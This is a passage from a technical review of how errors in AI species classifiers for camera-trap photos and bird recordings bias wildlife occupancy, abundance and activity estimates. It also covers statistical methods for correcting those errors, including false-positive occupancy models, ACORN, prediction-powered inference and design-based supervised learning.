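The recall lost to a strict cutoff depends on the species. In *A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates*, Katsis, Rhinehart and colleagues (2025) studied howler monkeys in Belize, whose calls are loud and distinctive. People listened to the clips above each cutoff, so false positives didn't affect the estimates. Moving the cutoff from 0.77 to 0.95 kept the occupancy estimate within one percentage point of their best figure, since most of the confirmed calls scored 0.95 or more. Above 0.99, the estimate differed from that figure by up to ten points. Choosing a cutoff was harder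 for birds in a European city. At the settings that worked best, BirdNET missed five species that experts had identified, according to *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring* (2025). Lowering the cutoff to 0.54 would have recovered three of them but added nine species that weren't there.

A third approach combines the scores. Balantic and Donovan (2019), in *Dynamic wildlife occupancy models using automated acoustic monitoring data*, distinguish errors on single sounds from errors on a whole survey, such as a day of recordings. To find the chance that a survey contains at least one real detection, they multiply the probabilities that each detection is false and subtract the product from one. Three detections with probabilities of 0.56, 0.88 and 0.71 of being real give a 98 percent chance, which passes their 95 percent threshold. But sixty detections with a probability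 of 0.05 each would also pass. That result is right if one in twenty such sounds really is the target species, but badly wrong if the true figure is one in a thousand.

### What breaks the arithmetic

These calculations assume that every image from an empty site has the same small, independent chance of error, but real errors cluster. One bobcat in bad light can be misclassified as a lynx in three photos from a single burst, which is enough to satisfy the three-detection rule.

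The effect of clustering by site is less obvious. Suppose empty sites still average one false detection each, but all the false detections occur at the tenth of sites where bobcats are common, at about ten per site. Only 10 percent of empty sites now have a false detection, instead of the 63 percent the formula predicts, so the single-detection rule does much better. The three-detection rule does slightly worse, because nearly all of those sites pass it. The false sites are also all in bobcat habitat, so a map based on them would wrongly show lynx living there.

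Saeed and colleagues found an extreme case when they ran BirdNET on recordings from a savanna in Zimbabwe and a zoo in Abu Dhabi. The software reported Tawny Owls, a woodland bird that does not plausibly live wild in Abu Dhabi, 466 times at the zoo and never in the savanna, with scores as high as 0.999. These detections probably came from captive animals or from sounds not made by birds. A filter based on which species occur in the region removed them, but a higher cutoff or a rule about repeated detections would not have.

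Error rates can also differ more mildly between sites. *Integrating multiple sign types to improve occupancy estimation for inconspicuous species* describes surveys of pikas, small mountain relatives of rabbits, in which false detections of pika calls averaged 4.3 percent but ranged from 0.5 to 8.6 percent between study sites. The surveyors had probably heard real pikas calling from outside the site. Correcting every site with the average would remove too many detections at some sites and too few at others. Errors can also cluster by time of day, and Meliane and colleagues (2026) found that correcting for false positives noticeably changed an animal's inferred daily activity pattern.

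Specificity may also depend on whether the species is present. *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (Haucke, Harrell and colleagues, 2026) compared classifier scores for images and recordings labelled as not containing a species. For most species, these scores were higher at sites the species used than at sites where nobody had detected it. Wrong labels explain part of the difference, and classifier bias may also contribute. Whatever the cause, an error rate measured at occupied sites may not apply to empty ones, and the build-up formula requires the rate for empty sites.

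A classifier's error rate also changes from place to place. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested one general model, BioCLIP 2, on 546 camera traps. Its accuracy, averaged over species, was above 90 percent at 161 cameras and between 50 and 80 percent at another 162. They gave the model a list of the species to expect at each camera, so a user without one might see worse results.

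Error rates also change over time at a single camera, because seasons, vegetation and the mix of animals change. Jeon and colleagues retrained the model on earlier photos from each of 20 cameras, using the simplest method, and tested it on the next period. Average accuracy was 53 percent, compared with 76 percent without retraining. A more careful method reached 82 percent, so retraining can work, but a model's accuracy on last season's photos is a weak guide to its accuracy on the next season's.

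Sometimes the original error rate was too low. In a separate test on labelled animal calls, Saeed and colleagues measured an accuracy of 70 percent when they split short snippets of sound at random between training and testing, but 41 percent when they kept all snippets from a recording together in either training or testing. The random split had let the classifier train on pieces of the same calls it was tested on.

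The Rogan–Gladen correction works well when prevalence changes, as long as recall and specificity stay the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) reports that researchers have mostly tested counting methods under that condition and have paid much less attention to other kinds of change.

### Errors that average out and errors that push one way

Random errors are as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it, so they largely cancel as the data grow. Systematic errors push the estimate in one direction, and more data only make the wrong answer look more certain. In Royle and Link's simulations, under the conditions that gave 72 percent instead of 60, the ordinary model's average estimate was 72 percent whether there were 100, 200 or 500 sites.

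Overall accuracy counts a missed lynx and a false lynx as the same kind of error. The three invented classifiers below each label 10,000 photos, 500 of which show a lynx, and each makes 500 mistakes.

| Lynx missed | Other animals labelled "lynx" | Accuracy | Total labelled "lynx" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 95% | 500 |
| 0 | 500 | 95% | 1,000 |
| 500 | 0 | 95% | 0 |

All three classifiers have the same accuracy, but one gives the correct total, one gives double the correct total, and one gives zero. Even the balanced classifier can misstate a change over time. If the number of lynx photos falls from 500 to 250 the next year, and the classifier's recall and specificity stay the same, it will label about 382 photos "lynx". The estimated decline will then be 24 percent instead of 50 percent.

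The classifier's errors also stop cancelling out once someone turns the photos into a map, because the missed lynx and the false lynx are usually at different sites. A false detection at an empty site can only change its status from unused to used, and a missed lynx elsewhere doesn't reverse that. So even if the errors in individual photos are completely random, the errors in site status are systematic.

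Discarding uncertain labels can add a bias of its own. Cohen, Schliep and colleagues (2026), in *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data*, used AI to score the body condition of deer from photos. They warn that throwing out low-confidence results could distort the answer if confidence is linked to the thing being measured. If the software's confidence were lower for thin deer, for instance, removing low-confidence scores would make the herd look healthier than it is, even if the remaining scores were more accurate.

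Some direct evidence suggests that a classifier's quality is only a loose guide to the quality of the estimate. Haucke and colleagues fitted occupancy models for 50 bird species and 25 species from camera traps. Before experts had reviewed any labels, a classifier's quality was only moderately related to how closely its results agreed with those from a fully expert-labelled dataset. Some imperfect classifiers did well, but a good accuracy score can't replace checking the estimate itself.

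## What happens to wildlife estimates when AI labels replace expert labels

Since 2021, several teams have made each wildlife estimate twice from the same photos, once with experts' labels and once with a classifier's. Some found the classifier's labels good enough to use without human review, but others got estimates from them that were two or three times too high.

Expert labels can also be wrong. Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues (2025), in *Essential tools but overlooked bias*, had three mammal specialists label photos from southern Spain. When a detector found something in 1,357 photos that the specialists had marked empty, they looked again and changed 370 of the labels.

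### Estimates that matched

In 2021 most ecologists used classifiers only to sort photos before people checked them. Whytock, Świeżewski and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ecological analysis of camera trap data*, tried using a classifier without human checks. They trained it on about 347,000 photos from Central African forests, then ran it on 23,868 photos from 227 cameras in Gabon that had supplied no training photos. Its top prediction was correct for 78 percent of the Gabon photos.

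They then fitted occupancy models for four species and compared the AI-based and expert-based estimates at each of the 227 cameras. After they discarded AI labels with a confidence below 90 percent, the experts' estimates explained 91 percent of the variation in the AI-based estimates for leopards, 82 percent for both golden cats and forest elephants, and 10 percent for chimpanzees. No cutoff improved the chimpanzee result much. The two sets of labels gave similar numbers of species at each camera and similar times of day at which each of the four species was active, provided the cutoff was above 70 percent.

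*Trade-off between deep learning for species identification and inference about predator-prey co-occurrence* reports a result similar to the one for the three well-behaved species. For the Eurasian lynx and its two main prey species, AI labels produced much the same pattern of shared sites as correct labels did, although the classifier's accuracy was only average.

In the largest recent test, a Washington State University and Google team led by Daniel Thornton ran SpeciesNet fully automatically. Ferguson reports that the results agreed with the experts' in roughly 85 to 90 percent of cases, on measures such as where animals occur and which environmental factors affect them. According to The Applied Ecologist, the AI-based models recovered many of the same relationships with gradients such as elevation. Because SpeciesNet is a general classifier, this test is better evidence for agencies without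 their own software than a test of a model built for one forest.

Thornton's team attributes the result to how occupancy models use data. A lynx that visits a camera repeatedly gives the classifier several chances to identify it, so one missed photo rarely changes whether the site counts as used. The team cautions that the study covered only a small subset of the species that cameras may photograph, and that very rare or easily confused species remain a problem. Dan Morris of Google, a coauthor, helped create SpeciesNet. His involvement is a reason to want replication by others, but little reason to doubt the comparison.

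### Rabbits in Doñana

The clearest failure comes from Doñana National Park in Spain, where Santoro and colleagues had 35 cameras. They compared expert labels for 51,588 photos with labels from volunteers on the website Zooniverse and from two AI models. They trained one model, EfficientNet, mostly on photos from the park. The other, DeepFaune, is a general classifier for European animals. The researchers fitted occupancy models to the first 30 days of data from each set of labels. The table gives the median occupancy estimate across the study area for three groups of animals, in percent.

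| Animals | Experts | Volunteers | EfficientNet | DeepFaune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 98 | over 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Badgers | 76 | 83 | 54 | 69 |
| Rabbits and hares | 24 | 17 | 55 | 76 |

Deer were in about a quarter of the photos and used nearly the whole area, so false detections could add little to the estimate of the area they used. Rabbits and hares were in fewer than one photo in a hundred and used about a quarter of the area, but with DeepFaune's labels they seemed to use three-quarters of it. Disease has greatly reduced the number of rabbits, which are the main prey of the endangered Iberian lynx, so this error could make the lynx's food supply look much safer than it is.

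The volunteers missed more rabbits, hares and badgers than EfficientNet did, but their estimates were closer to the experts', probably because their precision was better.

To test whether this holds generally, Santoro and colleagues simulated surveys in an invented landscape of 10,000 cells. They varied how widespread the species was and how easily cameras detected it, then added errors to the records so that recall and precision ranged from 50 to 100 percent. Precision had by far the strongest effect on the error in the occupancy estimate. Raising precision by one standard deviation reduced the error by 0.621 on the scale of their analysis, while the same improvement in recall reduced it by only 0.027.

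The ordinary occupancy model corrects for missed animals but not for false detections. A later photo can also make up for a missed animal, but nothing later in the survey removes a false detection. When precision was low, the estimates were even worse for species that cameras detect easily. At 50 percent precision, there are as many false detections as true ones, so a species with more true detections also has more empty sites wrongly marked as used.

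The simulation scattered false detections at random, whereas real ones cluster, so it shows the relative importance of the two errors better than their size in a real survey. It also doesn't explain why both AI models' badger estimates were too low overall. The experts' labels gave badger estimates ranging from 40 percent in some parts of the park to 81 percent in others, while DeepFaune's labels gave between 66 and 73 percent nearly everywhere. A map based on DeepFaune's labels would therefore be of very little help in choosing which part of the park matters most for badgers.

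Two features of the study probably made the AI look worse than it would in careful use. The study used only 35 cameras over 30 days, so a few false detections can change an estimate substantially. Santoro and colleagues also set DeepFaune's confidence cutoff to 0.25, the lowest value it allows, which kept labels that many users would discard.

### Stricter cutoffs and empty photos

A higher cutoff is the obvious response, and the evidence for it is mixed. Lonsinger, Dart and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy of machine learning image classification for automated occupancy-based monitoring*, tested it in Utah on black-tailed jackrabbits, kit foxes and pronghorns, which differ greatly in size and way of life. They used labels from two people per photo as the benchmark and compared six cheaper methods with it:

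- one person labels every photo;
- software removes the empty photos and one person labels the rest;
- an existing classifier labels the species;
- the same classifier does so, but only labels with at least 95 percent confidence count;
- the classifier labels the species after extra training on photos from the region;
- the retrained classifier does so with the 95 percent cutoff.

Species labels from both the original and the retrained classifier led to wrong occupancy estimates and wrong conclusions about how the animals use space, even though the classifiers had a high overall success rate. The 95 percent cutoff did not consistently help.

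In Whytock and colleagues' study in Gabon, raising the confidence cutoff for AI labels greatly improved the elephant estimates but made the species counts worse. Without a cutoff, the AI's count rose by 0.93 species for each additional species the experts found at a camera. With a 90 percent cutoff, it rose by only 0.75, because the cutoff removed real species along with false ones. Even a 70 percent cutoff discarded more than a quarter of the labels. An agency that wants both a species list and an elephant map from the same photos may need two cutoffs.

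In Utah, the estimates were reliable when the software only separated empty photos from the rest and a person named the animals, which cut manual work by 97.7 percent. This suggests that an occupancy estimate can stay reliable when the software misses some animals, presumably because the animal is photographed again. The result is relevant to Idaho's wolf survey, where staff never see the photos that the software discards, but Idaho estimates wolf numbers with a different method, which may be more sensitive to missed animals.

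Removing empty photos can cut the manual work by 97.7 percent only if nearly all the photos are empty. In Thornton's surveys, blank photos are often 60 to 70 percent of the total, and removing them still leaves people with tens of thousands of animals to identify. His team wanted to eliminate that remaining work.

### Species that look alike

Agencies often care more about what affects an animal, for example whether it does better inside a national park, than about how widespread it is. Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, tested whether researchers can answer such questions with AI labels. They used 176 cameras in the Maasai Mara in Kenya and 148 in and around Bardia National Park in Nepal. People labelled 82,300 photos from Kenya and 40,308 from Nepal, then checked a tenth of the photos of each species and relabelled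 any species with more than 3 percent errors.

Bevan and colleagues trained classifiers on the earlier photos from each place and tested them on later ones, keeping only labels with at least 70 percent confidence. They left out birds, livestock, mixed groups of similar species and any species with fewer than 20 expert labels in the test photos. That left 20 mammal species in Kenya and 8 in Nepal. They also deliberately degraded the training data by mislabeling up to half of the photos or removing up to 99 percent of them.

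The classifiers' count of species at each camera stayed close to the experts' count with up to 10 percent of the training labels wrong, or with half of the training photos removed. Beyond 10 percent wrong labels, the classifiers became less confident, more of their labels fell below the confidence cutoff, and rare species disappeared from the results. Changing the model design made almost no difference.

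The results for single species were less dependable. In Kenya, the experts' labels showed occupancy rising with distance from settlements, farms and other human infrastructure for four species and falling for three, with little evidence of either for 13. The classifiers consistently recovered the responses of elephants and zebras, even with a tenth of the training photos. They missed the response of the eland, a large antelope, and only sometimes found that of the topi, another antelope.

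Bevan and colleagues also found responses that the experts' labels did not support. For example, Grant's gazelle seemed to prefer sites near people. The researchers suspect that the classifiers mixed it up with Thomson's gazelle, which looks very similar, was more common near people according to the analyses, and had ten times as many training photos (5,580 against 543).

A hypothetical example shows how one species can appear to take on another's behaviour in this way. Suppose Grant's gazelle uses 30 percent of sites everywhere, while Thomson's gazelle uses 80 percent of sites near people and 40 percent of those far away. If the two species occur independently and the classifier wrongly reports Grant's at half of the sites with Thomson's, Grant's will appear at 58 percent of the near sites and 44 percent of the far ones. It will seem to prefer sites near people, although it uses both kinds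 equally. If the false detections had been equally likely at every site without Grant's, both figures would have risen by the same amount and no preference would have appeared.

Resemblance between species seems to matter at least as much as the number of training photos. The classifiers got elephants right with 549 training photos, almost the same number as they had for Grant's gazelle.

In Nepal, the experts' labels showed that the nilgai, another large antelope, used unprotected land more than the national park. No classifier found this difference under any of the settings. The nilgai had only 185 training photos, compared with 391 for the grey langur monkey. The classifiers did consistently find that langurs and chital deer were more common in the park.

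For the sambar, a large deer that was also more common in the park, the best-trained baseline model missed the response, while some of the deliberately damaged models detected it. As training got worse, the classifiers labelled more kinds of animal "sambar", and by chance the false detections produced a pattern in the right direction. Anyone who compared only the final conclusions would have counted this as a success for the damaged classifiers.

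Agreement rates need similar caution. Thirteen of the 20 Kenyan species showed little evidence of a response, so a classifier that found no response for any species would have agreed with the experts on 65 percent of them. The 85 to 90 percent agreement in Thornton's study is well above that, but interpreting it also depends on how many of the relationships estimated from expert labels were clear.

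Confusion between similar species may also explain the false chimpanzee labels in Gabon. At the 70 percent cutoff, chimpanzees made up 2.2 percent of the photos, and Whytock and colleagues' classifier found 88 percent of them with a precision of 83.5 percent, so false chimpanzee labels made up about 0.4 percent of all photos. Gorillas also made up 0.4 percent of the photos, and the classifier did no better on them than a program that never gives the label "gorilla". If it labeled most of the gorillas as chimpanzees, those errors would account for nearly all of the false chimpanzee labels.

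Whytock and colleagues instead blame missed chimpanzees, and one of their checks supports this. Agreement was much stronger when they compared the AI with the expert labels on only the photos that passed the cutoff, so discarding the other photos caused some of the error. But the chimpanzee estimates were also wrong when they used no cutoff and discarded nothing, so both errors probably contributed.

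### Accuracy is a weak guide to the estimate

A regulator or agency that requires a minimum classifier accuracy may not get reliable wildlife estimates. Bevan and colleagues tested how four common classifier scores, including precision and recall, related to the agreement between estimates from AI labels and expert labels. For occupancy, they compared the size of each species' response to people or protection in the two sets of results. Agreement was weakly related to classifier quality when they varied the model or the number of training photos, and unrelated when they varied the share of wrong training labels. Haucke and colleagues also found a loose relationship between classifier quality and the estimates.

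One harmless reason is that occupancy estimates can stay accurate even when many photos of a common animal are lost. Estimates of when an animal is active depend on every photo, and they were more strongly linked to classifier quality. Most species still had an overlap between 0.8 and 1 with the experts' activity curve, where 1 is a perfect match. Worse training mainly made animals look more active by day than they are, which is a serious mistake if someone wants to know whether a species is becoming nocturnal to avoid people.

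When a classifier missed a species entirely, there was no estimate to compare, so Bevan and colleagues point out that their measure of accuracy ignores these cases. This makes the worst classifiers look better than they should, and may have weakened the measured link between classifier accuracy and the accuracy of the wildlife estimates.

The studies also measured different things. Bevan and colleagues and Thornton's team looked largely at how occupancy changes along a gradient, and Santoro and colleagues at how high it is. A classifier that falsely detects rabbits evenly across a park will badly overestimate occupancy but may still correctly show that rabbits prefer scrub. These papers would probably disagree less if they all reported both quantities.

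### Counting animals

Many decisions depend on how many animals there are, and for these estimates the direction of the error varies with the method.

The most favourable result for unchecked AI labels comes from wallabies and pademelons, a smaller relative, on King Island off Tasmania. In *Confidence Thresholds*, Anschau, Denman and colleagues (2026) estimated the animals' numbers from about 119,000 photos taken over seven weeks. Three people took around two weeks to check the AI's labels. The team then repeated the estimate with unchecked labels at four confidence cutoffs, and the estimate at 0.75 was very close to the one from checked labels.

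Anschau and colleagues used Royle and Nichols's method, which estimates how many animals are at a site from how often any are detected there. If each animal has a 20 percent chance of being photographed in a given week, a site with one animal has detections in 20 percent of weeks and a site with two has them in 36 percent. Suppose the classifier also wrongly reports an animal in a fifth of the weeks when the single animal is not photographed. The one-animal site then has detections in 36 percent of weeks and appears to have two animals. Anschau and colleagues accordingly found that avoiding false detections in empty weeks mattered more than catching every week with an animal.

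Their task was easier than most for two reasons. They treated the two species as one class, which avoided the look-alike problem, and they had already checked the photos by hand, which was the only way they knew that 0.75 was the right cutoff. A manager without hand-checked photos would have had to guess which of the four cutoffs to use.

For chimpanzees, automation tends to produce estimates that are too low. *Deep in the Jungle* (2026) automated a method called distance sampling, which corrects for the animals a camera misses by measuring how far away the photographed ones are. It estimates the probability of detecting an animal that is within a distance *w* of the camera:

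detection probability = (2 / *w*²) × ∫ *r* · *g*(*r*) d*r*, for *r* from 0 to *w*

Here *g*(*r*) is the chance of detecting an animal at distance *r*, and the factor *r* accounts for the area in view growing with distance. The estimated density is the number of observations divided by this probability and other terms, so if the probability is too high, the estimated density is too low.

All the computer-vision methods in the study overestimated the distances to animals. In the simplest case, where a camera detects everything up to some distance and nothing beyond it, the estimated detection probability grows with the square of that distance. Overestimating distances by 10 percent would then raise the probability by 21 percent and lower the density estimate by about 17 percent. The detector also missed almost a thousand observations, which lowered the density estimate further. A test of species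 labels would have missed both errors because neither involves a wrong species.

Where researchers can tell individuals apart, by spots or stripes for instance, the usual error goes the other way. They photograph a population twice and count how many animals appear both times. If each survey records 20 animals and 8 appear in both, the estimate is 20 × 20 / 8, or 50 animals. If someone mistakes two of the eight for new animals in the second survey, only six matches remain and the estimate rises to 67, about a third higher.

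The snow leopard study *Identification errors in camera-trap studies result in systematic population overestimation* found that such duplicates, called "ghosts", inflate population estimates. People made the mistakes in that study, and experts made a third fewer than non-experts. The same mistakes inflate the estimate when software matches the animals. Wrongly merging two animals into one lowers it, so a matching program's cutoff can make the estimate too high or too low.

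### Familiar and unfamiliar places

Training a model on local photos does not always improve its results. Santoro and colleagues' own model, trained mostly on photos from Doñana, did better than the general model on rabbits but worse on badgers, and it still doubled the rabbit estimate. SpeciesNet did well in Thornton's three study areas without being trained for them. In Utah, extra training on regional photos did not solve the problem.

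The tests differ in how unfamiliar the photos were. Bevan and colleagues tested their classifiers on photos taken later in the season by the same cameras that had supplied the training photos, and they warn that small training sets could do more harm at new sites. Whytock and colleagues ran a harder test, using entirely new cameras. But they note that Central African surveys follow similar rules, with cameras at about the same height and animals passing at a predictable distance, so their new sites looked much like the old ones. The classifiers might do worse in open country, where animals appear at any distance.

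Evidence on birds suggests that region can matter a great deal. *Passive acoustic monitoring predicts higher avian diversity metrics than traditional bird surveys* (Doohan, Hoefer and colleagues, 2026) compared BirdNET's results from sound recorders in eastern Australia with surveys by people. The recorders gave higher values on every measure of diversity. This comparison is harder to interpret than the ones with photos because recorders run for much longer than a person's survey, so some of the extra species were probably real.

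BirdNET made substantially more wrong identifications in the tropics than in temperate areas, and Doohan and colleagues caution against relying on classifiers alone in regions with little training data. If an agency used the unchecked labels to compare species richness in the two climates, some of the tropics' apparent richness would come from BirdNET's mistakes.

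## Statistical methods that correct for classifier errors

Researchers who know that a classifier makes mistakes can still use its labels without checking every photo. They can account for the mistakes in their statistical model, or have experts check a sample of the labels and adjust the estimate by the errors the experts find.

### Occupancy models with and without false detections

The standard occupancy model has two parameters. One is ψ (the Greek letter psi), the probability that the species uses a site. The other is p, the probability of detecting the species during one visit to a site that it uses. For a camera, a "visit" is usually a day or a week of photos. If a site has y detections in T visits, and y is at least one, the probability of that record is

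ψ × p^y × (1 − p)^(T − y)

For a site with no detections, the model adds the probability that the species uses the site but was missed on every visit, ψ × (1 − p)^T, to the probability that it doesn't use the site, 1 − ψ. Multiplying the results for all sites gives the likelihood, which measures how well given values of ψ and p fit the data. Software then searches for the values with the highest likelihood.

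Royle and Link replaced p with two parameters: p11, the probability of a detection on a visit to a used site, and p10, the probability of a false detection on a visit to an unused one. Every record now has two possible explanations, even if it contains detections:

ψ × p11^y × (1 − p11)^(T − y) + (1 − ψ) × p10^y × (1 − p10)^(T − y)

Setting p10 to zero gives the standard model again.

Suppose a species uses 20 percent of sites, each site is visited five times, and the chance of recording the species on a visit is 50 percent at a used site (p11) and 5 percent at an unused site (p10). Under Royle and Link's model, a site with one detection has a 16 percent chance of being used. The chance is 78 percent with two detections and 99 percent with three. The standard model puts all of these sites at 100 percent. Royle and Link's model raises the probability gradually as detections accumulate, whereas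 a rule requiring three detections has a sharp cutoff. Their model also adjusts to the length of the survey.

In their simulations, this model's estimates averaged close to the true 60 percent, but individual estimates could be far off. With 100 sites, a 40 percent detection rate and a 10 percent false-detection rate, the standard deviation was 21 percentage points. It fell to 5 points when the detection rate was 80 percent and the false-detection rate was 5 percent. The correction is therefore least precise for animals that are hard to detect.

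### Different explanations for the same records

The two halves of the formula have the same form, so different sets of values can give the same likelihood. Royle and Link give an example in which a species uses 80 percent of sites, observers detect it on 70 percent of visits to those sites, and they falsely report it on 40 percent of visits to the others. The likelihood is the same if the species uses 20 percent of sites, with 40 percent detection and 70 percent false detection. No amount of data of this kind can distinguish the two cases. Royle and Link choose between them by assuming that detections are more common at used sites than at unused ones. This is reasonable for any classifier worth using, but the estimates still become unstable when the true and false detection rates are close.

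Their assumption also doesn't account for differences between used sites. Observers recorded the Ovenbird, a small forest songbird, at 84 percent of the stops in Royle and Link's bird survey. The model with false detections put the bird at only 42.5 percent of stops, because it treated the few detections at some stops as mistakes. But some of those stops may have had one distant bird that the observers seldom heard, so the lower figure isn't necessarily better. Royle (2006), in *Site occupancy models with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that models with different assumptions about how detection varies can be impossible to distinguish using the data and still lead to very different conclusions. According to *Occupancy models for data with false positive and false negative errors*, the main challenge is to separate the two kinds of error while allowing for realistic variation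 between sites.

Modeling the camera and the classifier separately creates another ambiguity. Monchy, Etienne and Gimenez (2025), in *Using informative priors to account for identifiability issues in occupancy models*, split p11 into the probability that the camera records the animal and the probability that a person or classifier then identifies it correctly. They simulated surveys using values from a study of Eurasian lynx in France. Lynx used 80 percent of the simulated sites, and 30 percent of the visits when the camera recorded no lynx produced a false identification. With 36 visits per site, the standard model estimated on average that lynx used every site.

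Their own model fitted one set of simulated data equally well with two different solutions. In one, the camera records lynx on 50 percent of visits and the classifier has 93 percent recall. In the other, the camera records them on 90 percent of visits and the classifier has 66 percent recall. Both solutions gave an occupancy of 74 percent. The ambiguity therefore matters to an agency planning how long to leave its cameras out, but not to one that only wants to know how widespread lynx are.

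### Adding checked records, prior knowledge or scores

The most direct way to settle these ambiguities is to add some records that are certain. *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, by Miller, Nichols and colleagues, proposed models that account for both missed and misidentified animals. Monchy and colleagues explain that Miller's approach uses both certain and ambiguous detections at each site. If an expert confirms one lynx photo, then lynx use that site, which rules out the other explanation for the site's record. The unchecked labels at such sites then show how often the classifier reports lynx where lynx live.

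Monchy and colleagues wanted a method for surveys without such records. In a Bayesian model, every parameter starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what people know before they see the data. Developers often publish a classifier's recall, so the researchers turned that figure into a prior. They compared four priors: one that allowed any recall from 0 to 100 percent, one that allowed 50 to 100 percent, and a wide and a narrow distribution that both peaked at 90 percent. On average, the model overestimated the camera's detection probability by 13 percentage points with the first prior and underestimated it by 2 points with the narrow one. The choice of prior hardly affected the occupancy estimates.

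This was a favourable test, since the true recall in the simulations was also 90 percent. Monchy and colleagues warn that a wrong prior can bias the result. They expect a classifier's performance to carry over to new datasets when it has been adapted to them, but Jeon and colleagues measured wide variation between cameras, which makes published figures a risky basis for a narrow prior.

Models can also use the classifier's confidence scores. A cutoff can give scores of 0.99 and 0.76 the same label, although 0.99 is usually much stronger evidence that the species was there. ACORN, a method developed by Haucke and colleagues, uses the scores themselves. It assumes that scores from visits without the species follow one bell curve and scores from visits with it follow another, with a higher mean. Comparing the two curves at a given score shows how much more likely that score is if the species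 was there than if it wasn't.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that lynx use a site, and that a camera at a used site would record them on 20 percent of days. One day's classifier score is ten times as likely if the camera recorded a lynx that day as if it did not. This multiplies the odds that lynx use the site by 0.8 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8, and raises the chance from 20 to 41 percent. If nine more days all have scores that are ten times as likely without a lynx, each multiplies the odds by 0.82, and the chance falls to about 10 percent.

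The weak point is the assumption that scores follow bell curves, since real scores may not. An earlier version of the model estimated the curves and the occupancy together. Haucke and colleagues found that the occupancy part can then distort the curves to explain where high scores occur, and the distorted curves in turn affect the occupancy estimate. ACORN fits the curves first, using the scores and any expert-checked labels, and keeps them fixed when it estimates occupancy.

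ACORN also picks the records that experts should check next, favouring those expected to reduce uncertainty about where the species occurs and what affects it over those that would most improve the classifier. In tests on camera-trap images and bird recordings, it reached conclusions close to those from complete expert labels, with substantially fewer checks than methods that didn't target those questions. The tests excluded the rarest species, which are difficult to model even with complete labels, so they provide little evidence about the species that most need a status review.

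### Correcting an estimate with a checked sample

Two general methods from 2023 work for almost any classifier and many kinds of estimate, and don't require a model of how the errors arise. The first is prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) gives its estimator for an average, which for lynx photos is

estimate = λ × (average classifier label in the unchecked photos) + average of (expert label − λ × classifier label) in the checked photos

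A label is 1 for lynx and 0 for anything else, and λ (lambda) sets how much the estimate relies on the classifier. With λ at 1, the first part of the estimate is the classifier's output and the second is its average error. With λ at 0, the estimate uses only the expert labels.

The earlier classifier, with 90 percent recall and 95 percent specificity, labels 6.7 percent of photos "lynx" when only 2 percent show one. Suppose experts check a random 1,000 of the survey's 100,000 photos. In a typical sample they find 20 lynx, of which the classifier missed 2, and 49 other animals that it labelled "lynx". In this sample, the classifier overestimates the share of lynx photos by (49 − 2) / 1,000, or 4.7 percentage points. Subtracting this from the survey's 6.7 percent gives the correct 2.0 percent.

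If the checked photos are a random sample, the correction removes the bias however bad the classifier is. But the corrected estimate isn't always more precise than one based on the experts' 1,000 labels alone. The table shows the standard error in percentage points for this classifier and for a better one with the same recall and a specificity of 99.9 percent.

| Method | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99.9% |
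|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 0.39 | 0.18 |

Relying fully on the weaker classifier is worse than ignoring it. Even with the best λ, about 0.27, its 99,000 labels are equivalent to only about 300 extra expert checks. The better classifier's labels are equivalent to more than 5,000 checks.

The second method, design-based supervised learning, gives each photo a corrected label, which researchers can then use in a regression or other analysis:

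corrected label = prediction + (expert label − prediction) / π for a checked photo, and just the prediction for an unchecked one

Here π is the probability that the photo was chosen for checking. The prediction usually comes from a small model that combines the classifier's label with other information, but this example uses the label alone. If experts check 1 percent of the photos, each error they find counts 100 times. They find about 49 of the classifier's 4,900 false lynx labels, which subtracts 4,900 from the total, and about 2 of the 200 lynx it missed, which adds 200. The total falls from 6,700 to the correct 2,000.

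The corrected labels are right on average, though individual ones can look absurd. For example, a photo wrongly labeled as a lynx gets a value of −99 when an expert catches the error. The probability π that an expert checks a photo can also differ between photos, so a team can check suspicious ones more often as long as it records the probabilities.

### How well the corrections work in practice

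Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of the two methods in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*. They had four AI models label four sets of texts, then estimated how various features of a text related to its label. They compared the corrected estimates with those from expert labels for every text.

On average, design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference both came closer to the full expert result than a small expert sample alone did. Design-based supervised learning usually did better than prediction-powered inference, but on a dataset about misinformation it did worse than the expert sample alone at every sample size. The researchers couldn't explain why, but one possibility is that methods which multiply rare errors by large weights are unstable. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200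 expert labels. A random sample of 200 photos from the lynx survey would contain about four lynx, so the minimum number of labels for a rare animal is probably much higher.

*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that corrected regressions are more efficient when they use a language model's full set of probabilities rather than only its top label.

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2026) shows how much correcting for classifier errors can change a comparison between places. The study used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each of 29,238 speakers in recordings from five US cities as an official or a member of the public. Three research assistants labelled 1,761 speakers. Judged against these labels, Gemini correctly identified 77.7 percent of the members of the public and misclassified 5.9 percent of the officials as members of the public. Liu and colleagues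 then applied the Rogan–Gladen correction, which they describe as a special case of design-based supervised learning.

| City | Public share of speakers, observed (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brockton | 13.4 | 10.4 |
| New Brunswick | 28.6 | 31.6 |
| Asbury Park | 29.3 | 32.6 |
| Inglewood | 34.9 | 40.4 |
| Jersey City | 41.4 | 49.4 |
| All five | 29.9 | 33.4 |

The correction lowers the share in Brockton, where few members of the public speak and false labels outnumber missed ones, and raises it in the other cities. The gap between the highest and lowest city grows from 28 to 39 percentage points. Using the software's labels directly would have ranked the cities correctly but made them look too similar.

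### Errors that a correction can't reach

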